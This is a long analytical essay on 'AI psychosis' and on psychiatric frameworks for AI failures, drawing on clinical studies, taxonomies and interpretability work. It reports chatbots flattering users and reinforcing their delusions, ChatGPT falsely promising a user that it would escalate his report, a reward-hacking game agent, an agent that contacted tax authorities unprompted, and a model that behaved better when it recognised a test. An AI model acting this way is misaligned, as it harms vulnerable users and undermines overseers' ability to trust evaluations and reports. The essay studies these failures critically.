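Shen and colleagues asked clinicians to rate replies from three versions of ChatGPT to prompts with and without psychotic content, without telling them which version had written each reply. According to JAMA Network, all three versions often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to the psychotic prompts, although GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use.

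### The case against the name

Nielsen and Osler mainly object that the term "AI psychosis" covers too much. People have applied it to users who believe a chatbot connects them with angels and to users who fall in love with one, whether they have a long history of illness or none. Au Yeung and colleagues define it even more broadly, so that it could include a patient with an anxiety disorder whose worry and insomnia get worse. Such a patient usually knows that something is wrong, while a psychotic patient often doesn't. Nielsen and Osler also list the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, among the prominent cases, though they mention no psychotic symptoms in summarizing either one.

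They also doubt that a shared subject makes these delusions one illness. Jaspers distinguished the form of an experience, such as remembering or hallucinating, from its content, such as a white mouse. The belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. Grouping patients because they all mention AI could lead to the wrong treatment, just as grouping them because they all mention neighbours could.

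The claim that this is new bothers them too. Delusions have long incorporated the technology of the day. James Tilly Matthews, whose case dates from 1810, believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. In 1885 Kandinsky described a patient who believed people were tormenting him by using a special machine to put disturbing images in his head. When psychiatrists in the early 2000s wondered whether the experience of being a webcam was a new kind of psychosis, Stompe and colleagues warned that it might be "old wine in new bottles".

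This argument is persuasive about the content of the delusions, but the air loom never replied to Matthews. Hudon and Stip, who use "AI psychosis" as a description rather than a diagnosis, distinguish chatbots from earlier machines because a chatbot replies, mirrors the user's feelings and develops the user's themes. Nielsen and Osler largely agree, since they think the new element is the relationship between user and chatbot.

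Their objection about cause applies most strongly to the variant "AI-induced psychosis". Even in psychosis attributed to drugs, the drug seems to act together with some predisposition. They compare the term to "job loss psychosis", which would caricature how people become ill. Vulnerable people may also be the ones who seek out long conversations with chatbots. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident in San Francisco, describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers at the start of a manic episode. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and heavy chatbot use might be a similar sign. Sarma therefore prefers "AI-associated psychosis".

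Nielsen and Osler add that if chatbots could induce psychosis by themselves, clinics would probably see far more of it. This is evidence against a common effect but not a rare one. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so an effect on one user in a million would mean about a thousand people, spread across clinics worldwide.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot. López González, in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, adds that she had worked on language models and hoped the chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. She had also been losing sleep, and the chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." Grief, lack of sleep and the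 chatbot's encouragement may all have contributed to her delusions, but a single case can't show how much each of them mattered.

Finally, Nielsen and Osler worry about stigma. They argue that attachment to a chatbot is a predictable response to a product that companies built to invite it, much as viewers mourn a film character. If this attachment is called "psychosis", users may hide it from the relatives and doctors best placed to notice when something is going wrong. This is plausible, but Nielsen and Osler offer no measurements of it. The stigma that psychiatrists fear from "hallucination" is different because it would fall on existing patients.

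### The argument for keeping it

Despite these objections, Nielsen and Osler give a reason to keep using the term. An alarming name gets the public and politicians to ask what companies are releasing and who is responsible for the effects. Where regulation is weak, they write, "evocative terminology may be one of the few tools available" for holding companies to account.

They doubt that the pressure lasts. After a public uproar that they say was about sycophancy, OpenAI made ChatGPT less agreeable with GPT-5. Users complained that it was cold, and weeks later the company made it friendlier again. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the power of the word "psychosis".

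### Other descriptions and the remedies they favour

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares the extreme cases to a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. The natural remedy for a shared delusion is to separate the pair, and there is some support for this in chatbot cases. Taylor, who chairs psychiatry at the University of Michigan's medical centre, says in Michigan Medicine's *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk* that some delusions faded after the person stopped using the chatbot or asked a different one.

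Nielsen and Osler reject the comparison with folie à deux. In that condition, a psychotic person passes a delusion to a companion who isn't psychotic. But a chatbot can't be psychotic, and the user may be seriously ill. Current diagnostic manuals have also dropped folie à deux as a separate diagnosis.

Dohnány and colleagues, some of whom work for Microsoft AI or Google DeepMind, explain the process in plainer terms as two-way amplification. A user voices a suspicion, and the chatbot validates it because people rated such replies highly in training. The user grows more confident and says so. The chatbot bases its next reply on the conversation so far, including that message, so the reply expresses even more suspicion.

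The researchers simulated this loop with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user with a given level of paranoia and the other a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from paranoid to inquisitive. The two discussed a worrying incident at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because no human took part and the researchers had told some chatbots to reinforce paranoia, the simulation shows that the loop is possible but doesn't show how often it happens to people.

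The amplification account supports remedies that track a whole conversation. Dohnány and colleagues make several proposals, none of which depends on the comparison with *folie à deux*. They want developers to test models on long exchanges with simulated patients, detect when a model is reinforcing a belief, and tighten its safeguards when a user shows signs of vulnerability. They also propose a central service for reporting harm, modelled on the British "yellow card" scheme for side effects of medicines.

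*Hallucinating with AI* treats such delusions as spread across the person and the chatbot. It starts from a thought experiment about Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook so completely that, some philosophers argue, it is part of his memory. Otto trusts the notebook, always carries it and fills it with his own information. A chatbot can be just as accessible and personal, but it also replies like a companion. Sarai stored Chail's story and responded to it with approval. If delusions depend on this closeness, a developer could try to reduce it, for example by limiting what the chatbot remembers about a user or how much it presents itself as a friend.

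Nielsen and Osler propose "existential drift", a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary to a person, which can occur without delusion or illness. People normally keep their sense of what is real because others see things differently and say so, but a chatbot has no view of its own and tends to reflect the user's. Correcting individual facts wouldn't fix this, even if the corrections were always right. Their account supports more contact with other people as a remedy, which a developer can encourage but can't provide.

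Hudon and Stip come closest to deriving a product remedy from psychiatry. In therapy for psychosis, the therapist stays on good terms with the patient while gently questioning the belief and proposing ways to test it. They argue that an agreeable chatbot does the opposite, and suggest building the therapist's habits into it through reflective prompts and "reality-testing nudges". A clinical concept shaped this proposal, though someone who saw the problem only as excessive agreement might also have asked for a chatbot that raises doubts. Hudon and Stip report no trial of the nudges with psychotic users.

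### Twenty-eight patients in Tennessee

The largest study of patients so far appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then kept the patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters read each patient's notes, according to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*.

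Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the raters judged that 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use. That is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700. The search also found two other groups for comparison:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 | 61% |
| Delusions about AI, with no record of chatbot use | 28 | 29% |
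| Neutral chatbot use | 17 | 18% |

Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, says in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. Age might also explain part of the difference. Psychosis most often begins at around 18 to 21, and 22% of Americans in that age group use generative AI for mental health advice, according to RAND figures cited in University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*.

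The raters also assigned each chatbot a role, using categories from an article that Torous co-wrote. In 18 of the 28 cases the chatbot was an amplifier, which made existing symptoms worse, and in six it was the object of the delusion. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean guide to the study, reports that it was a catalyst, setting off new symptoms, in only three cases, which leaves one for the remaining category, co-author. Seventeen of the patients were in a first episode, so for at least 14 of them the raters didn't think the chatbot had started it. These findings support both Nielsen and Osler's doubts about the term "AI-induced" and their view that chatbots can make an illness worse.

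Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the investigators point to that model's known sycophancy. The rate rose about fourfold, from four cases in roughly 17 months to 24 in the next 23 months. But chatbots were also gaining users, and doctors who had read about AI psychosis may have become more likely to record that a patient used one.

The 0.013% figure is a share of all mental health patients at one medical centre, not the risk that a chatbot user will become psychotic. Lee points out that it is probably too low, because chatbot use doesn't enter the records if nobody asks about it. The raters also used a scale that no one had validated clinically, and they had to infer the chatbot's role from doctors' notes. A UCSF study is now collecting patients' chat logs, which could show whether symptoms or heavy use came first.

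### What companies, doctors and lawmakers did

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress more reliably and direct people to real-world help. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published later that month, says that more than 170 mental health experts contributed and that responses that missed the desired behaviour fell by 65% to 80%. OpenAI decided which behaviour was desired, and the percentages are hard to interpret without a starting rate, since falls from 50% to 15% and from 1% to 0.3% are both reductions of 70%. The addendum also introduced tests of emotional reliance on the chatbot, which is a milder problem than psychosis.

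Detection helps only if somebody acts on it. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged Brooks to believe that he had to save the world. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's side of the conversation. When Brooks tried to report what had happened, ChatGPT falsely promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Adler recommends, among other things, that companies not let a chatbot mislead users about what it can do, a remedy that doesn't draw on psychiatry. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages.

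In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test of realistic mental health conversations developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The next month the advocacy group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

Most advice to doctors has been to ask patients about their chatbot use. Psychiatric News, reporting on the study by Shen and colleagues, quotes a recommendation that clinicians do this routinely. Sheffield adds that they should keep checking in, and should acknowledge what patients are going through so that patients turn to clinicians and family for explanations. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire, based on those for gambling and gaming, about whether people can still complete tasks without a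 chatbot, prefer its company to that of friends or family, and believe it over human experts. No single answer is necessarily worrying, but a combination may be.

The law has been slower to address delusions. Dohnány and colleagues explain that the rules for medical software don't cover general-purpose chatbots, because companies don't market them as medical products. Families have sued instead, including those of Setzer and Raine. Illinois restricted the use of AI to provide therapy, and New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. The New York and California laws require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind some or all users that they are talking to a machine. The procedures concern suicide and self-harm, so a user who calmly believes that a chatbot has chosen him to save the world might never trigger them. If he sees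 the reminders, he could accept that he is talking to a machine and still believe that it has chosen him.

### Emergencies and quieter harms

The word "psychosis" is so grave that it might lead companies to look for emergencies and neglect milder problems. There is evidence of the neglect. OpenAI says in its launch of MentalHealthBench that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, leaving a gap in what is known about other mental health conversations. Dohnány and colleagues similarly criticize content filters, which they say catch openly harmful replies, such as those about suicide, but are poor at detecting a belief that grows a little with each exchange. In tests by Au Yeung and colleagues, models often suggested help when the danger was suicide or self-harm, but less often when it was financial ruin, isolation or harm to someone else.

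It is much less clear that the word "psychosis" caused this focus on emergencies. Suicides and the lawsuits that followed are reason enough to start with emergencies, and the state laws do so without mentioning psychosis. OpenAI says it focused on emergencies earlier because of how much they matter for safety. The researchers who adopted the label also did much of the early work on slower harms. Au Yeung and colleagues used it to justify a twelve-message test of agreement, when many sycophancy tests consisted of one question and one challenge. Their loose definition may have faults as psychiatry, but it also leaves room for milder cases.

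A stricter use of "psychosis" would exclude some of those cases, and they may be common. Sarma mentions a colleague's patient who worries about her health and describes the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day. Each time, it tells her that the ache sounds fairly normal and lists the symptoms that should make her call a doctor. A clinician rating any one of these replies would probably approve of it, and a crisis filter would not flag it. The harm comes from the repetition, which may be feeding her anxiety, and a product could detect it by counting how often she asks.

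## Diagnostic manuals and therapy for AI models

Doctors classify disorders using a system called a nosology, which helps them choose a treatment once they have a diagnosis. Since 2025 some researchers have tried to build one for AI. Unlike a single word such as "hallucination", a nosology would offer a procedure for describing a failure, diagnosing it, and choosing the matching remedy. The procedure is useful only if it leads to a better remedy than an engineer would choose from a plain description of the failure.

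### Thirty-two disorders

In *Psychopathia Machinalis*, Watson and Hessami (2025) list 32 disorders of AI systems, each with an English and a Latin-style name, and sort them along seven axes. They present the psychiatric language as an analogy and don't claim that machines suffer. They define a disorder as a persistent pattern that significantly impairs a system and goes beyond isolated errors or "simple bugs".

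| Axis | Disorders | What fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | 5 | Knowing | Synthetic Confabulation: plausible falsehoods |
| Cognitive | 7 | Reasoning | Obsessive-Computational Disorder: needless loops of reasoning |
| Alignment | 2 | Following human intent | Parasitic Hyperempathy: comforting the user at the expense of accuracy |
| Ontological | 7 | The system's account of itself | Hallucination of Origin: an invented childhood |
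| Tool and interface | 2 | Acting through tools | Covert Capability Concealment: hidden abilities |
| Memetic | 3 | Resisting harmful ideas | Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome: a delusion that user and chatbot reinforce |
| Revaluation | 6 | Keeping the original values | Übermenschal Ascendancy: discarding human constraints |

The entry for Synthetic Confabulation uses the invented court cases in the Avianca suit as its example. It attributes such errors to noisy or fictional training data and to training that rewards plausibility, and it recommends grounding. People already associated grounding with "hallucination", so the new diagnosis leads to the same remedy. The entry's account of the cause is also incomplete, since Kalai and colleagues proved that a model will make such errors even if its training text contains no errors.

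The entry for Parasitic Hyperempathy, which resembles sycophancy, is more helpful. It attributes the problem to training that rewarded niceness too much and proposes more balanced rewards as the fix. The advice is sensible, but it follows from the plain description of the cause and would be the same under any name.

Many of the manual's examples come from news stories, blogs and user posts, and some fit their disorders loosely. For instance, only a hypothetical superintelligence could develop Übermenschal Ascendancy by the manual's own scale, but the example is an agent that was researching taxes, decided to report its findings to the tax authorities, and tried to do so through outdated software interfaces.

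### Psychotherapy for models

Watson and Hessami hope that diagnosis will guide what they call therapeutic alignment. They expect outside controls to become insufficient as AI systems act more independently, so they want the systems to recognise and correct their own faults. They match five schools of psychotherapy with technical methods. Their version of cognitive behavioural therapy would check a model's written reasoning for contradictions, then fine-tune the model on corrected reasoning. Insight-oriented therapy would search for hidden goals with tools that examine a model's internal activity. In narrative therapy, developers would correct a model's false statements about its own past. Motivational interviewing would use questions to expose gaps between a model's stated values and its behaviour, and a fifth therapy would reconcile conflicting parts of the system.

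Some of these methods existed before anyone compared them with therapy. One of the manual's examples, Constitutional AI, dates from 2022 and has a model use written principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Calling a method a therapy could still help if the comparison helped engineers decide when to use it, but Watson and Hessami leave testing the matches to future research.

At least one of the manual's matches looks doubtful. It assigns the cognitive behavioural methods to Synthetic Confabulation, but a model can repeat an invention consistently, as ChatGPT did when it confirmed that *Varghese* existed. Checking those two answers for contradictions would have found none, so somebody had to look for the case in a real legal database.

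### What the pilot study measured

To find out whether people could apply the categories consistently, Watson and Hessami recruited 12 professional colleagues to diagnose 20 short descriptions of incidents. For each one, participants chose among three disorders. On average they picked the commonest answer 83.8% of the time. For two participants who rated themselves experts, Cohen's kappa was 0.70. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

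κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is one in three, a kappa of 0.70 means the two experts agreed on about 16 of the 20 descriptions. Three participants called themselves experts, so there were three possible pairs, but the paper reports the kappa for only one.

The 83.8% figure should also be compared with chance. If twelve people guessed at random among three answers, the most common answer would get 5.7 of the 12 votes on average, or 48%, because the votes would rarely split evenly. The participants were therefore about 69% of the way from guessing to complete agreement.

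The wording of the descriptions made agreement easier, because participants could often choose an answer by matching phrases. In one description a chatbot was "expressing fear of deletion", and one of the three choices is a disorder that "expresses fear of being shut down or deleted". Another description contains the phrase "lies about its own reasoning", which appears almost word for word among the answers.

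Even perfect agreement on a label would show only that people use it in the same way. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) gives the example of Thomas Sydenham, a seventeenth-century physician who grouped fevers by their timing. Doctors could agree that a fever came and went, but malaria, typhoid and heart infections can all produce that pattern, and they need different treatments. Psychiatry still has this problem. *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) describes a proposed redesign of the American diagnostic manual that would allow for biological markers.

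### Bugs with a diagnosis

Some of the 20 incidents have well-understood causes, so they test the manual better than agreement does. In March 2023 a fault in the software that stored temporary data for ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in rare cases, part of their billing details. The matching diagnosis is Cross-Session Context Shunting. The manual excludes simple bugs from its definition of a disorder, yet its table entry for this diagnosis lists the training factors as "N/A (implementation bug)".

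In August 2012, faulty trading code cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Participants could say that the system had detected false patterns, that its output had become chaotic, or that it had pursued the opposite of its goals, but they could not attribute the failure to a programming error.

A third incident concerns a routine for sorting three numbers, written by DeepMind's AlphaDev program. Given 2-1-1, the routine returned 2-1-2, which isn't a rearrangement of the input. The description attributes this to "internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals", and the nearest diagnosis is Operational Dissociation Syndrome. But the routine is a short list of instructions with no subagents. A programmer who knew only the input and output would look for the instruction that copied the wrong number.

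In a boat-racing game, a program learned to circle three buoys forever because this earned more points than finishing the race. The closest diagnosis is Inverse Reward Internalization, in which a system "systematically pursues the opposite of its goals". But the program pursued points very effectively, and the designers had awarded them for the wrong thing. From the plain description, the designers can see that they should change the scoring, whereas the diagnosis directs attention to the program. One of the 20 descriptions concerns a church that an engineer founded to worship AI, rather than a machine's behaviour.

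### Classifying by mechanism

In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026), who trained as a physician, argues for a classification of AI failures based on their causes. Doctors can't watch a liver fail, so they work from signs, tests and a list of known conditions. Engineers can't directly see why a model makes things up either, so Jeong argues that they could adapt the methods medicine has developed over centuries.

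In this scheme, existing techniques become treatments. Rewriting a prompt is "Shell Therapy", where the shell is everything around the model, such as its instructions and memory. Editing a few of the model's weights is targeted "Core Therapy", and full fine-tuning is the counterpart of chemotherapy. Jeong says this part of the framework is "entirely theoretical".

M-CARE, a format for case reports, applies the idea to 20 cases. Its five categories depend mainly on where the fault arises, for example in the weights, in the instructions, or in a conflict between the two. Jeong's best argument for this is that hallucinations can have different causes. One model may give false answers because its training data contains errors, and another because its instructions push it to answer even when its confidence is low. The first needs changes to its training and the second needs a better prompt, but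 a label based on symptoms would not distinguish them. Classifying by cause is an advantage over *Psychopathia Machinalis*, provided somebody has established the mechanism.

### One case from complaint to treatment

Case 4 concerns Hazel_OC, an AI agent on the social platform Moltbook. Over 30 days its human partner gave it 312 instructions, of which 76 were ambiguous, and it never asked what any of them meant. It interpreted 54% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Some of the mistakes led to rework, which took 51 minutes of the human's time and 136 minutes of the agent's. Asking would have taken about 35 minutes in total.

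Jeong diagnoses Clarification Aversion Syndrome and traces it to RLHF, on the theory that training penalised any display of uncertainty. The treatment was an added instruction telling the agent when to ask for clarification. No rework followed in a ten-day trial.

This evidence is weak. The agent both reported the data and proposed the cause, and models can give false accounts of their own workings, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it explained how it added two numbers. The reported figures imply about seven instances of rework in the first 30 days, or two to three every ten days. At that rate, ten days with no rework would occur by chance roughly one time in ten, even if the treatment had done nothing.

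The diagnosis also contradicts the treatment. Jeong argues that when a fault lies in the weights, changing the instructions alone is "palliative at best". This fault supposedly lies in the weights, but Jeong concludes from the trial that instructions can readily treat it. Even without the diagnosis, anyone annoyed by an assistant that never asks questions would probably have tried telling it to ask.

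Jeong grades the evidence for each case, and most grades are low:

| Level | Kind of evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Self-report or anecdote | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | Controlled experiment | 1 |
| 4 | Controlled experiment repeated by another group | 0 |

All eight cases at the lowest level come from one agent, Hazel_OC, and Jeong concedes that four of the conditions found in it may be aspects of a single condition.

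In the controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each could cooperate with or betray the other. Without special instructions, they both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Jeong then told one copy "Win first, be aggressive, be decisive" and the other never to lose, and the cooperation rate fell to about 20%. The case report calls this Shell-Induced Behavioral Override. The comparison is fair, though it covers only ten matches per condition. But the copies were following their instructions, and a developer who wanted cooperation would delete those instructions.

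Jeong also ranks five games by how much instructions changed play, from 0.75 for this one to 0.10 for chess. The ranking depends heavily on rescaling. A change of 22 percentage points in the measure chosen for Codenames, a word game, was scored 0.35, while a change of 24 points in a different measure for chess was scored 0.10. Jeong warns against comparing the distances between scores but maintains that their order is robust.

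### What the medical format adds

A good engineering incident report describes what happened, whom it affected, what caused it, and how the team fixed it and will prevent a repeat. M-CARE's 13 sections contain much of the same information under clinical headings such as "Presenting Concern" and "Prognosis". They also require alternative explanations and a grade for the evidence, which many incident reports lack.

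The GPT-4o update shows why the grade is useful. M-CARE places the case at level 2, so readers know that no controlled experiment has confirmed the cause. The diagnosis is that rounds of RLHF made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI was more specific and identified a new reward signal based on user feedback. An engineering team could add evidence grades to its reports without adopting any of the diagnoses.

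More broadly, Jeong hopes that reports in a common format will reveal patterns. Doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of case reports about unusual infections in previously healthy young men. Something similar could happen with AI if many developers reported failures in a comparable way, although one research group has written all 20 reports so far. Shared names would also make such reports easier to search.

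### Psychology in the laboratory

Jack Lindsey leads Anthropic's "model psych" team. In the podcast interview *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), he says that "psych" stands for "psychology or psychiatry or psychic" and that nobody really knows which. The team studies models' introspection, emotional reactions and personality. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model's personality is roughly that of a character it has learned to play. According to MATS's profile *Jack Lindsey*, the team also audits Anthropic's production models by looking for internal signs of deception, manipulation or awareness of being tested.

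In one audit, the researchers found internal activity that indicated a scenario was only a test. When they switched it off, the model misbehaved more often. Developers therefore have reason to distrust good behaviour in tests that a model can recognise. The method comes from neuroscience, Lindsey's original field, and involves no diagnosis.

Lindsey's reason for changing fields also weakens Jeong's comparison with medicine. A neuroscientist can record only some of an animal's neurons for a limited time, while an AI researcher can record all of a model's internal activity and repeat the same task as often as needed. Researchers still can't interpret most of what they record, so Jeong is right that the causes are hard to see. But engineers can run experiments that no doctor could perform on a patient, and they need to infer less from symptoms.

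### Persona vectors and the vaccine comparison

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a remedy that does treat failures as character traits. Its main examples are evil, sycophancy and a propensity to hallucinate. A researcher supplies the name of a trait and a description of it. Software then writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, and records the model's internal activity during the responses. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

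vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

Suppose two internal values average 0.9 and 0.2 in sycophantic responses, and 0.3 and 0.4 in other responses. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the vector (0.6, −0.2). Real vectors have thousands of values but are calculated the same way. Adding the vector to the model's activity tests whether it controls the trait. The sycophancy vector caused the model to flatter users, and the hallucination vector caused it to invent information.

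The researchers tested remedies on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned the models on data that produced bad traits, including a set of mathematics problems with wrong answers. Subtracting the vector after training suppressed the traits but could also lower the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Adding the vector during training worked better, because it limited the traits with little or no loss on MMLU.

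Anthropic loosely compares this second method to a vaccine, because it gives the model a dose of the trait during training. A vaccine prepares the immune system to respond to a later infection. The added vector instead shifts the model's activity in the direction that the bad data would otherwise push it, so training changes the weights less in that direction. The researchers then remove the vector. Nothing in this mechanism suggests that the model would resist the trait if it were later trained on more bad data without the vector, although the vaccine comparison would lead a developer to expect that protection.

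Developers can also use the vectors to predict which training data will cause problems. Models trained on the real conversations that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector became more sycophantic than models trained on random conversations. The method also flagged some samples that another AI model had missed. For example, requests for romantic role play tended to activate the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. A developer could remove such data whatever the vector was called.

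Wording affects this method unusually directly because the description of the trait is an input. Defining hallucination as contradicting a source might produce a different vector from defining it as inventing facts. Researchers could easily test the effect of the name itself by running the procedure with "hallucination", "confabulation" and "making things up", keeping the description the same, and comparing the vectors and how well each one works as a remedy.

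### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 20-question clinical test of how anxious a person feels at the moment. Given only the questions, GPT-4 scored in the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people. After a story about a trauma, such as a car accident or a military ambush, it scored in the high range. When a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell to a point in between, and Ben-Zion and colleagues attributed the drop to the relaxation exercise. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) examines this experiment, among others, in detail.

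GPT-4 may have produced both the rise and the fall in scores by continuing the text in a familiar way, since its training text describes how people feel after an ambush and how they answer questionnaires. Schulz and Scheuber tested this by asking other models to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes. The GPT-4 scores therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text, though the successful predictions don't rule out such a state.

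Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment with four models and found the rise and fall in all of them. In the original study, a vacuum-cleaner manual used as a neutral control had also lowered the score, but they did not replicate this effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell more after the relaxation texts than any model had forecast, so it may be worth looking more closely inside that model.

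Whatever the scores mean, the change lasted only while the story remained in the conversation, because GPT-4's weights stayed the same. A developer could remove the effect completely by starting a new conversation, whereas the relaxation text removed only part of it.

A similar study by Wekenborg and colleagues in 2026 used a mindfulness exercise to lower models' ratings of emotions such as sadness. The exercise also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had received no upsetting text. The drop therefore looks more like a general effect of calming language on later answers than like relief from distress.

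### A psychiatrist examines Claude

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a psychiatric assessment. An outside psychiatrist spent about 20 hours talking with an early version of the model, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious conflicts behind behaviour. The psychiatrist found "a relatively healthy neurotic organization", with excellent reality testing, exaggerated worry and no psychosis. The psychiatrist identified the model's main concerns as loneliness, uncertainty about its identity and a compulsion to earn its worth.

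The psychiatrist also wrote 475 emotionally charged or neutral prompts. Of these, 400 were meant to trigger one of eight psychological defences, such as denial or projection, and the other 75 were controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the responses using a clinical rubric and found defences in 2% of Mythos Preview's responses, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, 11% for Opus 4.1 and 15% for Opus 4. If the percentages refer to the 400 trials, about 8 of Mythos Preview's responses showed defences, compared with about 16 for Opus 4.6 and 60 for Opus 4. The difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could be due to chance, but the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4 is too large to be.

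The interviews raise the same doubt as the anxiety questionnaire, because a model that has learned from accounts of therapy may talk like a patient when it meets a therapist. The psychiatrist noted that this model was "hyper-attuned" to every word. The system card reports no second, independent psychiatrist and no comparison with a different school of therapy. Either could show how much the findings depended on the interviewer.

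Anthropic calls the assessments exploratory and says their implications for real behaviour are hard to predict. They do suggest, for instance, that the model may be mildly rigid and may suppress distress in order to perform. The card bases no changes to training on them. Its other sections are more immediately useful. Engineers found that the model often mistook correlation for causation when investigating faults in running systems, and concluded that it could not yet do this work alone. A model can have excellent reality testing in the psychiatric sense and still make this kind of mistake.

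### AI agents as models of human disorders

Wekenborg and colleagues instead propose studying language models to learn about mental disorders, and testing psychological treatments on the models before trials with patients. Researchers already use animals in this way. A rat that has received shocks it couldn't escape may later fail to escape shocks it could, and psychiatrists have studied this "learned helplessness" as a model of depression.

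Schulz and Scheuber set three conditions for a valid match between a machine and a human disorder. The first two are that an experience changed the machine and that only a process shared with people explains the change. Researchers can establish the first by comparing the machine with an identical copy that didn't have the experience. For the second, the most important alternative explanation for a language model's change is that the model extrapolated from its training text.

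If the change came from text in the conversation, researchers can ask other models to predict it, as in the anxiety study. If it came from further training, they can use a "told copy", a copy of the same model that reads a description of the further training but doesn't undergo it. When the told copy shows the same change, researchers can't distinguish the effect of undergoing the training from the effect of reading about it. Experiments on helplessness in rats don't have this problem, because rats can't read descriptions of it.

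Finally, the change must match one theory of the human process better than its rivals. For decades psychologists thought that helpless animals had learned that their actions made no difference. A rival theory held that passivity is the natural response to prolonged shock, and that animals learn to suppress it when they have control. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in the usual experiments. Amat and colleagues tested the two theories against each other by silencing a brain region in rats while they ended their shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, those rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the rival theory. An experiment on a machine would also need an intervention for which the theories predict different results.

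Schulz and Scheuber then audited 43 studies. Two language models from different developers applied the criteria and agreed on the final classification of 41. Eleven studies fully met the first condition. Another 25 partly met it, usually because they had compared identical copies but measured only a score. No test had ruled out extrapolation in any study of a machine trained on text. Three studies had compared a psychiatric theory with its rivals, all inconclusively.

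One of the 43 was the team's own study of learned helplessness, which used pairs of identical copies of a small language model. The two copies in each pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In all 16 pairs, the copy with control later learned a new task faster. The team rated its own result as untested because it hadn't run a told copy.

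Schulz and Scheuber recommend that, until a study meets all three conditions, researchers treat a therapy trial on a language model as a forecast of how patients would respond. The forecast could help them choose which treatments to test, but they would still have to check it against trials with patients.

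## Objections to describing machines in human terms, and the defence

Computer scientists were arguing about human terms for programs decades before researchers gave chatbots anxiety questionnaires. The objection covers everyday words such as "understands" and "wants" as well as clinical ones. The most developed defence of human terms is recent and comes from researchers who think an AI assistant behaves like a character from human writing.

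### Early warnings from computer science

In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that colleagues named parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs had. A programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021). He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post named after McDermott's paper, adds that McDermott admitted to the same bad habits.

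Mitchell makes the same complaint about the names of tests. After programs outscored people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", a headline said that a model had outperformed humans in understanding language. The test covered only a small part of that ability, and programs could do well on it by exploiting statistical shortcuts. The name "hallucination rate" can mislead in a similar way, since the figure Artificial Analysis publishes under that name counts wrong guesses.

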